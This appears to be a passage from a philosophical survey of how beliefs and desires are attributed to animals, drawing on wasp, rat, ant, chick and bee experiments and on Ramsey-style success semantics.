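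If the wasp has forgotten that she has just looked, she cannot conclude that she need not look again, and failing to do so hardly counts against her. But Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* inspects a nest once and then adjusts how much food she brings to it for the rest of that day and even the next, so at least one species of digger wasp can remember what she found. Cherniak points out that people often fail to connect two beliefs because they use them in different situations. Similarly, what a wasp learns about a growing larva may have no influence on how she brings in a caterpillar.

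The corrected record strengthens the case for attributing beliefs and desires to the wasps, but only modestly. The rule "when the cricket is at the entrance, go in alone" does not cover what ten of Brockmann's wasps did. A slightly longer rule might, because a simple response can weaken with repetition, and a wasp whose response had worn out would also skip the visit. Number 91 is harder to explain this way because she did something new that dealt with the particular problem she faced, but she was only one wasp on one slope. Cherniak presents his condition only as necessary for having beliefs, so a wasp could meet it and still have none.

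### Levin's objection

Levin (1988), in *Must Reasons be Rational?*, argues that beliefs and desires can explain what a creature does even if it lacks this much good sense. The principles that lead from its beliefs and desires to its actions need not come from logic or decision theory, be generally reliable, or resemble our own. She thinks considerably weaker conditions are enough.

Cherniak agrees that an agent need not follow logic and decision theory perfectly, since no finite creature does. The disagreement is over creatures whose principles mostly lead them wrong. Suppose a wasp wants the cricket inside, believes that the burrow is clear, and follows the principle of starting the last step again whenever the cricket has moved. In Fabre's test this is a terrible principle. But an observer who knows that she follows it can predict all forty visits, which an observer who expected her to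 act sensibly would get wrong every time.

This exposes a gap in Cherniak's argument. He says that every action would be equally probable if a believer did not have to be more likely to do appropriate things, but a creature with a known bad habit is much more likely to do some things than others. A foolish rule can make behaviour just as predictable as a sensible rule can, as with Datteri's robot vacuum cleaner.

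Evidence of human irrationality does not always count against Cherniak, though. Bortolotti (2018), in *Agency without Rationality*, observes that we can still predict people from their beliefs and desires when they are superstitious or prejudiced. But someone who throws salt over her shoulder because she thinks it wards off bad luck is acting appropriately given that belief, so she easily passes Cherniak's test even though the belief is unreasonable.

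Cherniak's condition also connects a desire with what it is a desire for, and Levin's objection does not remove this use. Imagine that the creature at the two dishes wants sweet food, knows where it is, and always does whatever it thinks will keep it from getting any. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly on this basis, but would have little reason to call the state a desire for sweet food, since it only ever drives the creature towards bitter food. If action is our only evidence, a desire has to lead towards its object at least some of the time.

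Someone who sides with Levin could say that we have more than the individual's actions to go on. David Lewis took this view in his later work. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels explain in *Delusions and Madmen* that he allowed that one individual's state might be a belief because of what states of that kind normally do in other members of its species. A *Sphex* that never broke out of the loop might then share a desire with those that do. On this view, desire is still linked to appropriate action, but through what is normal for the species rather than what the individual does.

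Smithies and colleagues argue that creatures could have beliefs that play no rational part in what they do or say. They imagine a whole species like this, whose members would still have beliefs because they would feel convinced that certain things were true. Whatever its merits for people, this proposal helps little with a wasp. Nobody knows whether a wasp feels convinced of anything, and if conviction can exist without any of its usual effects, we cannot find out by watching her.

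### The sugar trap

A wasp flies into a bottle baited with sugar water, fails to find the way out, and drowns. An observer might infer what she wanted by choosing the goal that best predicts where she ends up. If she wanted sugar, she should have gone in and left after feeding, whereas if she wanted to be in the trap, she should have gone in and stayed. By this method, the best explanation is that she wanted to be trapped.

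The same method gives absurd results in chess. A weak player who repeatedly plays a much stronger one loses most of the games, so losing is the goal that best fits the results. The method explains results by goals alone, although they also depend on ability.

One remedy is to attribute a false belief. The wasp wants to take food back to her nest and believes she can leave the bottle as easily as she entered it. Given that belief, going in was sensible, so her drowning involves an error and a failure but no lapse. Another remedy is to attribute poor competence. The chess player may be right about the rules and the position of every piece, but lose because it can look only two moves ahead and cannot work out what its moves will lead to. It can be hard to say which remedy suits the wasp. If she keeps flying into the glass, she may mistake it for open air, or she may just be bad at searching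 for a way round it.

Both remedies are easy to abuse. An observer could claim that the drowned wasp was trying to reach the next valley and believed that the bottle was a shortcut. Cherniak's condition does not rule this out, because under it an action's appropriateness depends on the creature's own beliefs, and a strange enough belief makes any action appropriate. Calling the wasp incompetent without saying what she is bad at would likewise excuse anything she did.

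An excuse is more credible if it also explains something besides the failure. Wasps leave flowers and fallen fruit without difficulty, so a wasp that treats the bottle as one more place she can leave is relying on something that is nearly always true. The belief about the next valley has no such support, so an observer would have to invent it for this bottle and another for the next. If every failure needs its own false belief, the explanation is as long as the list of failures.

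Sometimes we should conclude that an agent acted irrationally. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) warns that strong principles of charity, which tell an interpreter to avoid finding people irrational, are likely to prevent us from understanding their behaviour and to slow progress in improving it. A chess coach who blames every loss on a mistaken belief about the position will never tell a player that he ignores threats he has already seen. Similarly, an observer determined to find the *Sphex* rational could suppose that she had a new worry about the burrow on each of her forty visits.

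A better way to tell whether a system lacks a goal or pursues it badly is to make success easier. If the weak chess player sees that it can win in one move, it should play the move if it wants to win and avoid it if it wants to lose. For the wasp, the observer could widen the bottle's neck. If she flies out and carries food home, it is very hard to argue that she wanted to be trapped. If she stays, the result is less clear, because she might be exhausted.

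Brockmann's experiment included a test of this kind. After moving the prey to fifteen new places, she put it back where the wasp had left it, and every wasp dragged it in, including the twelve that had repeated the visit every time. Those twelve had not lost interest in getting the prey inside, which fits the idea that they had that goal and pursued it badly. But a fixed rule for dragging in prey found at the right spot would produce the same result, so the test can't show that they had a goal.

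## Rats at a lever and ants on stilts: telling desires from beliefs

An experimenter can sometimes tell whether an animal has a goal or only follows a fixed rule by changing just one of the states that supposedly guide it and watching what it does.

A rat that gets food pellets by pressing a lever may press because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them. If so, changing either the desire or the belief alone should make it press less, whether by making it averse to pellets or by teaching it that pressing no longer affects whether it gets them. But the rat may have no such desire or belief, only a habit, formed by past rewards, of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Making it averse to pellets should then make no difference until it presses again and gets one.

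### Putting a rat off its food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then they put some of the rats off the earned food and the others off the free food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). After several pairings the rats ate less of it. Finally, the experimenters gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. The rats that had been put off the earned food pressed less than those put off the free food.

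Withholding the food in the final test is essential, because a rat that received pellets could press, taste something disgusting and press less afterwards without having known what the lever would produce. To press less without getting pellets, it has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty.

The free food rules out some simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one of the foods, so a general loss of appetite would have affected both groups. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days. In the second they alternated within each session, so the rats received both in the same setting, and the result was the same. Adams and Dickinson also retrained the rats afterwards and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

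Long training can remove the effect, so that rats keep pressing for a food they no longer want. Such habits tend to form sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, each pellet requires a certain number of presses on average, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time, and pressing beyond a modest rate gains almost nothing. Dickinson's explanation is that a habit takes over when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it does and how much it gets, as when a rat always presses at the same high rate and so never finds out what happens when it stops.

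An experiment that used video clips as rewards fits this explanation. Participants who could choose between two actions throughout training later avoided the action that played a clip they had grown tired of. Participants who practised each action just as often, but with only one available at a time, chose the two equally.

The overtrained rat resembles Jay when he goes to Sally's party out of habit. If the rat still believes that pressing brings the food it now dislikes, each press is a lapse. But if it has lost that belief, as Dickinson suggests, its desires and beliefs no longer give it a reason to press or not to press, so pressing is not a lapse. An observer who saw only the pressing could not tell these cases from each other or from the purposeful pressing of a rat early in training.

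### Did the illness change a desire or a belief?

Making a rat ill might change its beliefs but not its desires. Perhaps it always wanted wholesome food and has now learned that pellets cause illness. It would press the lever less whether its beliefs or its desires had changed, so Adams and Dickinson's result does not show which changed.

Balleine and Dickinson found a way to separate the two possibilities. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. If the rats had learned that the solution was a sign of coming illness, this one experience should have made them press less in a later test without reward. But only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness leaves a hidden association with the taste, and that a rat learns the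 solution is not worth working for only when it drinks it again and finds it disgusting, a process they call incentive learning.

Hunger works in a similar way. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reports in *On Being Simple Minded*, from the same line of research, that hungry rats press the lever for a food no more than nearly full rats do, unless they have previously eaten that food while hungry. They have to learn from experience how much better it is on an empty stomach.

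The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained hungry rats to earn pellets with one action and sugar solution with another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats immediately reduced the action that had earned that food, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this was because Rescorla's levers and chains were, in effect, closer to the food. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, and illness had immediately reduced the pushing but not the pressing.

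They tested the idea on 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately after a session with the solution, and the other half six hours later, which in earlier experiments had been too late to put rats off it. The next day, with no solution available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately. Some then tasted the solution again, and they performed the first action less than rats given water, while the second action was unaffected.

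A rat can therefore begin a sequence of actions as though the solution were worth having but hesitate at the last step, and no single desire explains both. Balleine and colleagues attribute the last step to a Pavlovian process, in which signs of food attract or repel the animal directly, and the first step to the value the rat has learned to place on the solution. If they are right, the first step is the better guide to what the rat wants, and until the rat tastes the solution again, it wants something it would now find disgusting.

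These results count against the idea that the rats merely came to believe that the solution causes illness, but they don't rule out every explanation based on belief. An observer could say that the rat always wants something pleasant, falsely believes for a while that the solution is pleasant, and corrects the belief when it takes a sip. This explanation predicts the same behaviour as a change of desire, much as the two accounts of the creature that went to the left dish predicted the same movements.

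### Changing what the rat knows about the lever

Experimenters can also keep the food the same and change what pressing does. Carruthers reports that Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats press less as the connection between pressing and food gets weaker. They also produced something very like a false belief in the rats. They made food arrive independently of pressing, so that only some deliveries happened to follow a press. When a signal, such as a sound, accompanied the other deliveries, the rats kept pressing as if it produced food. People who pressed a space bar to make a figure appear on a screen made the same mistake.

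An observer has a reason to call the rats' pressing an error, because the experimenters had given them misleading evidence about the lever and had done nothing to make food more attractive. The rats behaved as they should have if that evidence had been sound.

### Ants on stilts

The Saharan desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders in search of food and then walks home in a straight line, often across ground with no landmarks. It tracks the direction and length of each stretch of its outward path, and continuously combines them to work out the direction and distance of the nest. It gets directions from the sky. How it measures distance was unclear until 2006, when Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the old idea that it keeps a tally of its strides.

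Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder, then caught them at the feeder. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them off halfway along the tibia. Then they gave each ant some food to carry and set it down in a second, parallel channel. A homing ant walks steadily until it reaches roughly where the nest ought to be, then makes a U-turn and paces to and fro, looking for the entrance. The centre of this search shows how far the ant expected to go.

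The researchers tested the altered ants again after their next walk from the nest to the feeder, which the ants made on their stilts or stumps. The median distances for groups of 25 ants were as follows.

| Legs on the way home | After walking out on normal legs | After walking out on the same altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

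If an ant takes as many strides home as it took on the way out, stilts added before the return trip will make it walk past the nest, and stumps will make it stop short. On the next trip its strides are the same length in both directions, so the error disappears.

The size of the errors is a little harder to explain. The researchers filmed other ants and found that strides averaged 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. The stride length on stumps predicted those ants' undershoot reasonably well. But the ants on stilts walked about 50 per cent farther than normal ants, although their strides were only about 14 per cent longer. The researchers could predict a distance of 14.25 metres by supposing that these ants walked at 0.48 metres per second, but they had measured a speed of 0.29. In a follow-up study, they compared strides taken at the same frequency, and the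 predictions agreed with the distances.

The ants on stilts still had the goal of reaching the nest, but they misjudged how far away it was. If stilts had made ants want to walk further, or stumps had made them want to give up early, the same legs should have had the same effect on the next trip, but they didn't. The ants went wrong only when the legs they walked home on differed from the legs they had walked out on, which is when counting strides would mislead them about distance. They were also carrying food, as ants do when heading home, and at the end of the walk they searched the way ants search for a nest. If an ant takes the nest to be further along the channel, it is sensible for it to walk on. In the terms used for the thermostat, the ants made an error that led to a failure, but they had no lapse.

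The candle under the thermostat made it hard to say whether the device was wrong about the room or right about its own temperature. Someone could likewise say that the ant on stilts is right about how many strides it has taken, rather than wrong about how far it has come. But there is more evidence against this reading than there was for the thermostat. Wittlinger and his colleagues concluded that ants take account of the length of their strides, which varies with speed and load, as well as the number, although they evidently do not correct for bristles glued to their feet. According to a symposium abstract from The Company of Biologists, ants also judge distance from how their surroundings appear to move past them. Strides and passing scenery are very different sensations, but both are evidence of how far the ant has come. Bennett takes this kind of pattern to show what a belief is about.

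An ant that only wanted to take a certain number of strides would also have no reason to start searching once it had taken them.

### Chicks that chased their food

A mistake about distance may not be enough to show that an animal has beliefs. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend a stricter test that they had proposed in 1990. They allow an explanation in terms of belief and desire only if there is experimental evidence that an action depends on a desire for some outcome and on an instrumental belief, a belief that the action brings about that outcome. The action must change when the animal's desire for the outcome changes (the desire criterion) and when the animal gets new information about whether the action produces the outcome (the belief criterion). A rat's lever pressing meets both criteria, at least until it becomes a habit.

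Approaching food can meet the desire criterion but fail the belief criterion. In an experiment by the psychologist Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl receded as chicks approached it. They could get the food by moving away, but they kept chasing the bowl. Psychologists call this arrangement an omission schedule, because the experimenter omits the reward when the animal makes a certain response. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, notes that such responses may still depend on how much the animal values the food. Rats, for example, approach a food less once they have eaten their fill of it or it has made them ill.

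It is hard to say what mistake Hershberger's chicks were making. A chick that runs at the bowl seems to want food and to know where it is. Running there would work if the bowl stayed put, so an observer could say that the chick falsely believes it will. But the observer would then have to explain why repeated failure did not correct that belief. Heyes and Dickinson offer the simpler explanation that the chick's approach does not depend on any belief about what approaching will achieve.

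### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food about 30 per cent of the time. This might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching the bowl brings food, just as an angler who catches something on one trip in three keeps going back.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal because food always followed it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Since the signal no longer led to food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking, which cancelled the food once more. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

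The pigeon started pecking again after food had arrived on trials when it did not peck. That food was no evidence that pecking produces food, so a belief that pecking works, kept alive by occasional success, does not explain why the pigeon resumed. The pigeon may still have expected food after the signal, but that expectation would have triggered the pecking without making it sensible. The reply is convincing about the pigeon but less conclusive about the chicks, because it depends on their behaviour having followed the same cycle.

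Allen and Bekoff also argued that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, since we can always explain an unexpected result by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty, finds that they work no harder for sugar solution, and concludes that they are not acting on a desire for it. This would be a mistake if the rats had never drunk the solution while thirsty and so had never learned its value in that state. A negative result is therefore weak evidence by itself. But Heyes and Dickinson thought the greater danger was attributing beliefs and desires too readily. People can see them even in a sunflower turning to the light, so anyone who thinks that animals really have these states should say what would count against it.

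A third objection was that these tests ignore the conditions in which a species evolved. A chick's ancestors never met food that ran away when approached. Heyes and Dickinson answered that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural conditions whatever causes it, so researchers can find out whether an animal is acting on beliefs and desires only by changing the usual consequences of its actions. This is a good reason to use strange situations, but animals that fail in them may still have beliefs. A driver whose steering suddenly reversed would turn the wrong way for some time, but she would still have beliefs about steering. The stronger evidence against the chicks is that they kept failing when they had every chance to learn.

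Finally, Allen and Bekoff suggested that a state could have content even if it did not lead to action through a belief about means and ends. A bee's map of its surroundings might be an example. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could know that the map meant something to the bee, and not just to the scientist studying it, unless it guided behaviour that made sense given what it showed. The ants on stilts come close to meeting this demand, because they walked to where the nest would have been if their step count had measured distance reliably. But they show no sign of believing anything about what walking achieves, so they do not meet the belief criterion.

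### Dretske's stricter sense of minimal rationality

The philosopher Fred Dretske used "minimal rationality" in a more demanding sense than Cherniak, who requires only that an agent perform enough appropriate actions. In a 2006 chapter titled "Minimal Rationality", Dretske required that the meaning of an internal state explain the behaviour, so being useful is not enough. Blinking when something flies at your face is useful, but you would do it even if you knew a sheet of glass was in the way.

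An animal can meet Dretske's condition without thinking about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He thinks rats, dogs and infants act purposively only in the first way, and Dretske's condition does not require the second.

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes Dretske's theory, presented in an earlier book, that learning allows meaning to explain behaviour. Suppose that a certain state of a rat's brain indicates a lever because it occurs only when a lever is in front of the rat. While in this state, the rat happens to press the lever, and food arrives. After a few repetitions, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates a lever. If the state had occurred at random, the rat would mostly have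 pressed when no lever was there and received no food.

Dretske holds that from then on the state has the function of indicating a lever and can be wrong, for instance if a picture of a lever sets it off. In his view, this makes it a simple belief. The corresponding desire is the rat's tendency to form such links when they lead to food.

A thermostat also has a state that indicates something and causes something. Dretske explains how it differs from the rat by distinguishing what triggers a process from what set the process up. A fall in temperature triggers the heating, but a person set up the process by wiring the thermostat to the furnace. In the rat, its own experience set up the equivalent link. The ant on stilts is an intermediate case. It learns a new distance on every trip, but it probably inherits the link between that distance and how far it walks home. If so, natural selection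 set up the link in its ancestors, and Dretske's theory seems to exclude the ant's walk home from minimal rationality.

Ludwig objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. It is therefore hard to see how a state could become a belief by coming to cause one kind of movement. In the devaluation experiments, a rat that believes the lever produces pellets will press if it likes pellets and hold back if they disgust it, so the belief has to explain both. Dretske's simple account, in which learning connects a state to pressing, best fits the overtrained rat, whose pressing no longer depends on what it wants.

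Ludwig's other main objection is that a state acquires its function by coming to cause pressing, so having the function cannot explain why it came to do so. It came to cause pressing because it had indicated levers in the past. A defender of Dretske could reply that mentioning the function indirectly refers to that past, but then we might as well mention the past directly. Ludwig also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would readily explain her actions by her reasons, although she has had hardly any time to learn anything.

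### How simple a mind can be

Carruthers accepts that rats reason about means and ends, but he denies that an animal must do this to have beliefs and desires. If you want a beer and remember there is one in the fridge, you walk to the kitchen without first thinking that walking will get you there. In the same way, a bird can fly to its hidden food because it wants the food and remembers where it is, without any belief about what flying causes.

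Carruthers still sets a demanding standard. The animal must really have two separate kinds of state, beliefs that guide action and desires that motivate it. It is not enough that describing the animal this way is useful. These states must be made up of parts and must combine in ways that depend on their contents. He agrees that fixed routines, such as the one in the *Sphex* story, do not meet this standard. But an insect could have beliefs as well as fixed routines, just as people have both beliefs and reflexes such as sneezing.

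His main example is the honey bee. Suppose a bee has the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. It flies 200 metres north when it is at the hive and wants nectar, and 200 metres south when it is at the nectar and wants to go home. The bee uses the same information both times, and what it does depends on its goal. This is what an experimenter would hope to see after changing an animal's desire without changing its beliefs.

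Carruthers argues against the sceptical view that the bee has no general beliefs, only a set of specialised devices that each turn a certain input into a certain kind of flight. He counts at least five tasks that would need their own device, including scouting, returning to the hive and following the directions in another bee's dance. He finds it wildly implausible that each device would repeat much the same demanding calculation of distance and direction.

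This is a good argument against devices that share nothing, but a weaker one against a single navigation system that supplies several fixed routines, with the bee's bodily state selecting the routine. Carruthers answers that bees also weigh different kinds of information against each other. They don't dance to advertise even a rich source of nectar if it is too far away, and bees watching a dance ignore it if the distance is too great. The bee must therefore combine information about the food and its distance before deciding. A fixed formula could do this weighing, but if it takes in separate states about the food and its location, and uses them according to their contents, it is not clear what more the sceptic is asking for.

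The most striking evidence Carruthers mentions is also the least secure. In experiments that James and Carol Gould described, bees trained to visit a boat in the middle of a lake returned and danced, but no other bees flew out to it. As the boat was moved closer to the far shore, more bees went. This would suggest that bees check a dance against what they know of the landscape. But Carruthers reports the result only as a claim, and he notes that other scientists could not directly replicate a related experiment in which James Gould found that bees use mental maps.

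The philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint gives another reason for thinking these states too specialised to be beliefs. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a rose is red and that a lemon is yellow must also be able to think that a rose is yellow and that a lemon is red. A bee choosing a new home can represent how far each possible site is from the hive, but it probably never represents how far one site is from another. Carruthers replies that the bee may be able to do so but have no interest in it, just as people can think about whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks but hardly ever do.

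The comparison does not quite work, because a person can have the thought about mountains as soon as someone suggests it, whereas Carruthers allows that bees may be unable to work out the distance between two sites from what they already know. It would be better to drop the demand for complete generality, as Hurley does. She argues that an animal can have reasons for action within "islands of practical rationality", where it can pursue one goal by different means, use the same means for different goals, and make mistakes. It need not transfer what it knows to other situations. On this view, a bee may have reasons of its own even if they concern only food, its nest and the routes between them.

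By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, Hershberger's chicks are not acting on belief and desire when they chase the food, because they take no account of what chasing does. By Carruthers's standard, a chick could still want the food and have a true belief about where it is, even though it has never learned that running towards the bowl drives it away.

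## Ramsey's chicken: working out a belief from the success of action

An experimenter who has shown that an animal acts on a belief still has to say what the belief is about. One way to find out is to ask under what conditions the resulting action would succeed.

In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and wastes food if they aren't. Ramsey suggested that this is enough for us to say the chicken believes they are poisonous. On this view, we can call a set of actions a belief that p when the actions are useful if and only if p is true. The belief is therefore true when the actions are useful.

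Ramsey said only that this view "might well be held" about simple beliefs. He then turned to beliefs that people express in words. He noted that such a belief has no single effect on what a person does and may lead to action only in particular circumstances.

"Useful" is also too loose. If the chicken leaves a harmless caterpillar uneaten and so happens to walk away just before a hawk lands, leaving it was very useful, but not because of anything about the caterpillar. In his 1990 version, Jamie Whyte instead considers whether the action fulfils the chicken's desires.

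### Two desires and one belief

Success semantics is the theory that a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which acting on it fulfils one's desires. Whyte, quoted in *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012), defines the truth condition as what guarantees that the action which the belief and any desire would together cause will fulfil that desire. Whyte meant this definition to apply to every belief, including those that Ramsey had set aside.

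The words "any desire" matter because the same belief leads to different actions when an animal wants different things. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, explain that the belief's truth condition is whatever must be so in the world for the action to succeed, whichever desire is behind it, rather than the action's result, which changes with the desire.

Suppose the chicken is looking at one of the caterpillars. When the chicken is hungry, it wants to eat the caterpillar unless that would make it ill, and it leaves the caterpillar alone. When a rival hen has been bullying it, it wants to make her ill, and it pushes the caterpillar towards her. She eats anything that lands in front of her. A bird with an upset stomach will be ill after eating any caterpillar, but at most one of the two birds has an upset stomach.

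| Circumstance | Hungry: leaves the caterpillar alone | Spiteful: pushes it towards the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar poisonous | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Caterpillar harmless, chicken's stomach upset | Succeeds | Fails |
| Caterpillar harmless, rival's stomach upset | Fails | Succeeds |
| Caterpillar harmless, both stomachs sound | Fails | Fails |

If we looked only at what the chicken does when it is hungry, we could not tell whether it believed that the caterpillar was poisonous or that its own stomach was upset. Leaving the caterpillar alone succeeds in either case. But the chicken's upset stomach would not make the rival ill. Both actions succeed only if the caterpillar is poisonous, so this is what the chicken believes.

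We have to describe the hungry chicken's desire carefully. If the chicken wanted only to avoid getting ill from the caterpillar, leaving it alone would succeed whether or not it was poisonous. We then couldn't work out what the chicken believes from when its action succeeds, so missing a safe meal has to count as a failure.

We also have to look for the weakest condition that guarantees success. The caterpillar's being poisonous and green guarantees it too, but the color is irrelevant. Ramsey's wording avoids this problem because he asked for a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient.

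Two desires may not be enough to identify the belief. If both birds had upset stomachs, both actions would succeed with a harmless caterpillar, and we would need a third desire to rule this out. We have less evidence of what an animal believes if it uses its information in only one way. Ramsey's own chicken, unlike the honey bee, uses what it knows only to avoid the caterpillars.

The formula covers what a belief would cause as well as what it does cause, so the chicken need not have bullied anyone. This also helps answer the common objection that false beliefs can be useful. Dokic and Engel mention a fighter who fights better because he falsely believes that he won't get hurt. The belief helps him win this fight, but it would mislead him if he were deciding whether to bring bandages.

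### Beliefs that are less than certain

Whyte's formula works only for beliefs that agents hold outright. Dokic and Engel describe someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and stays at home because she doesn't want to risk a wet picnic. Staying at home gets her what she wants whether or not it rains, so we can't work out from its success that her belief is about rain.

The usual reply is that a partial belief is about whatever would guarantee success if the agent held the belief fully. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* rejects this reply, using a bet that pays $500 if a proposition is false and costs nothing if it is true. Someone who is fairly sure that the proposition is true should still take the bet, although she wins only if she is wrong. If she were certain, she would have no reason to take it. The reply therefore explains what her belief is about by how a more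 confident person would act, and leaves out much of what she actually does.

A chicken that is only fairly sure a caterpillar is poisonous might take a small peck to test it. To apply the reply, we would have to know which of the chicken's inner states would, if stronger, make it avoid the caterpillar altogether.

### Counting the beliefs together

An action usually depends on several beliefs. If the rival hen is not hungry after all, pushing a poisonous caterpillar towards her will fail, even though the chicken is right about the poison. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected to success semantics on the ground that someone can be right about one thing and still fail because of "rubbish in her head" about another.

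Whyte's answer was to start with all the beliefs behind an action and treat the action's success condition as the truth condition of the whole set. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) gives an example. A man wants bread. He believes that the shop near his home is a bakery, that it is open, that bread costs about three dollars and that he has the money, so he walks there. On another day he wants a bread recipe. He still believes that the shop is a bakery, but he also believes, among other things, that his friend works there and that bakery workers know recipes, so he calls his friend. The two plans otherwise depend on different facts, but both succeed only if the shop is a bakery. The belief they share therefore has the content that the shop is a bakery.

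The procedure resembles solving simultaneous equations. Each action supplies an equation and each belief is an unknown, so we need enough actions that depend on different combinations of beliefs. If the chicken pushed caterpillars only when it also believed that the rival was hungry, that action alone would not be enough to tell the two beliefs apart. We would need to see what the chicken did when it wanted something that depended on only one of them.

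The drawback is that to interpret one belief, we now have to know how the animal would act on it in combination with many other beliefs and desires. That may be reasonable for people, who use the same belief in many plans, but a simple animal may not have enough plans to compare.

### The cupboard door

An agent's action may fail even if all its beliefs are true. The philosopher Robert Brandom raised this objection in 1994, arguing that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to success. Nanay illustrates it with someone who wants cookies and correctly believes that they are in the kitchen cupboard. She has never thought about the door, which is locked, so she does not get the cookies even though none of her beliefs is false.

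We could say that she did falsely believe the door would open. But then she would also need beliefs about every other obstacle that might have stopped her. The philosopher John Perry pointed out that a person reaching for a glass of water would need a belief about gravity, because on the Moon the same movement might throw the water in their face. It is hard to believe that a person has all these beliefs, and even harder to believe that a chicken does.

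Whyte replied that a single belief can cover all the obstacles. Anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and if that belief and the others are true, the action is bound to succeed. Nanay responds that this belief can be understood in two ways, and the theory fails on both. It might be a belief we need in order to be motivated to act. But we often try things without being sure they will work, and someone who does not believe that the door is stuck need not believe that it isn't. Alternatively, it might be whatever belief has to be true for success to follow. Its truth then guarantees success by definition, which makes the theory uninformative.

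Dokic and Engel instead defend Whyte's principle by holding that many of the beliefs behind an action are implicit. When I succeed in lifting a glass, I am in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table, even if I never think about glue. But González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this works only when the action succeeds. To explain a failure, we need a false belief about the obstacle, but failing to lift the glass gives me reason to think that something was holding it, so I am not in a position to know that it was free.

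González de Prado Salas thinks Nanay is too quick to say that the theory becomes empty. Even if the belief about obstacles is trivial by itself, we might still learn something about the other beliefs by comparing actions. His main objection is that the comparison may never remove all the obstacles. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. I might cook pasta in it, which will fail if the pasta is rotten, or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C, which will fail if the water is very salty. Comparing the two actions removes the pasta and the salt from the content of my belief. But both actions will fail if the air pressure is extremely low, or if someone knocks over the pot. I can remove these obstacles by considering more actions, but there may always be another that affects all of them.

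The chicken example has the same problem. Suppose a farmer is about to pick up the poisonous caterpillar and mix it into the chicken's own feed. Leaving the caterpillar alone will not keep the chicken well, and pushing it towards the rival will not make the rival ill. The condition that guarantees the success of both actions is therefore that the caterpillar is poisonous and no farmer interferes. Few people would say that the chicken believes anything about the farmer, but with only two actions to compare, the method cannot leave him out of the belief.

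Perry suggested requiring success only in normal conditions, which would exclude cases where a farmer meddles. But "normal", like Stalnaker's "optimal", then needs an explanation that does not rely on what the chicken believes. This is one reason some philosophers turn to biological function.

Blackburn proposes looking at what explains an agent's success when it is not an accident. If a bird keeps catching insects, the position of the insect helps to explain why, so the bird's inner state can refer to the insect. But its catches also depend on gravity and the state of the air. González de Prado Salas doubts there is a principled way to decide which of these factors belong in the explanation, since this seems to depend on what the person asking wants to know.

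### Making success more likely

Nanay claims only that truth makes success more likely, not that it guarantees it. He limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that directly guide an action. To pick up an apple, I have to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly what it weighs. Getting these right makes me more likely to succeed, though the apple might still explode when I touch it.

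Nanay requires a correct representation to raise the chance of success whatever else is in the agent's mind. Ordinary beliefs do not meet this requirement, since being right that there are cookies in the cupboard will not help someone who is wrong about where the cupboard is. But if my hand is already reaching for an apple, representing the apple's position correctly helps me to grasp it, whatever I believe about apples or kitchens. This answers Blackburn's objection about rubbish in the head. A locked door is also no longer a counterexample, because a correct representation only has to make success more likely.

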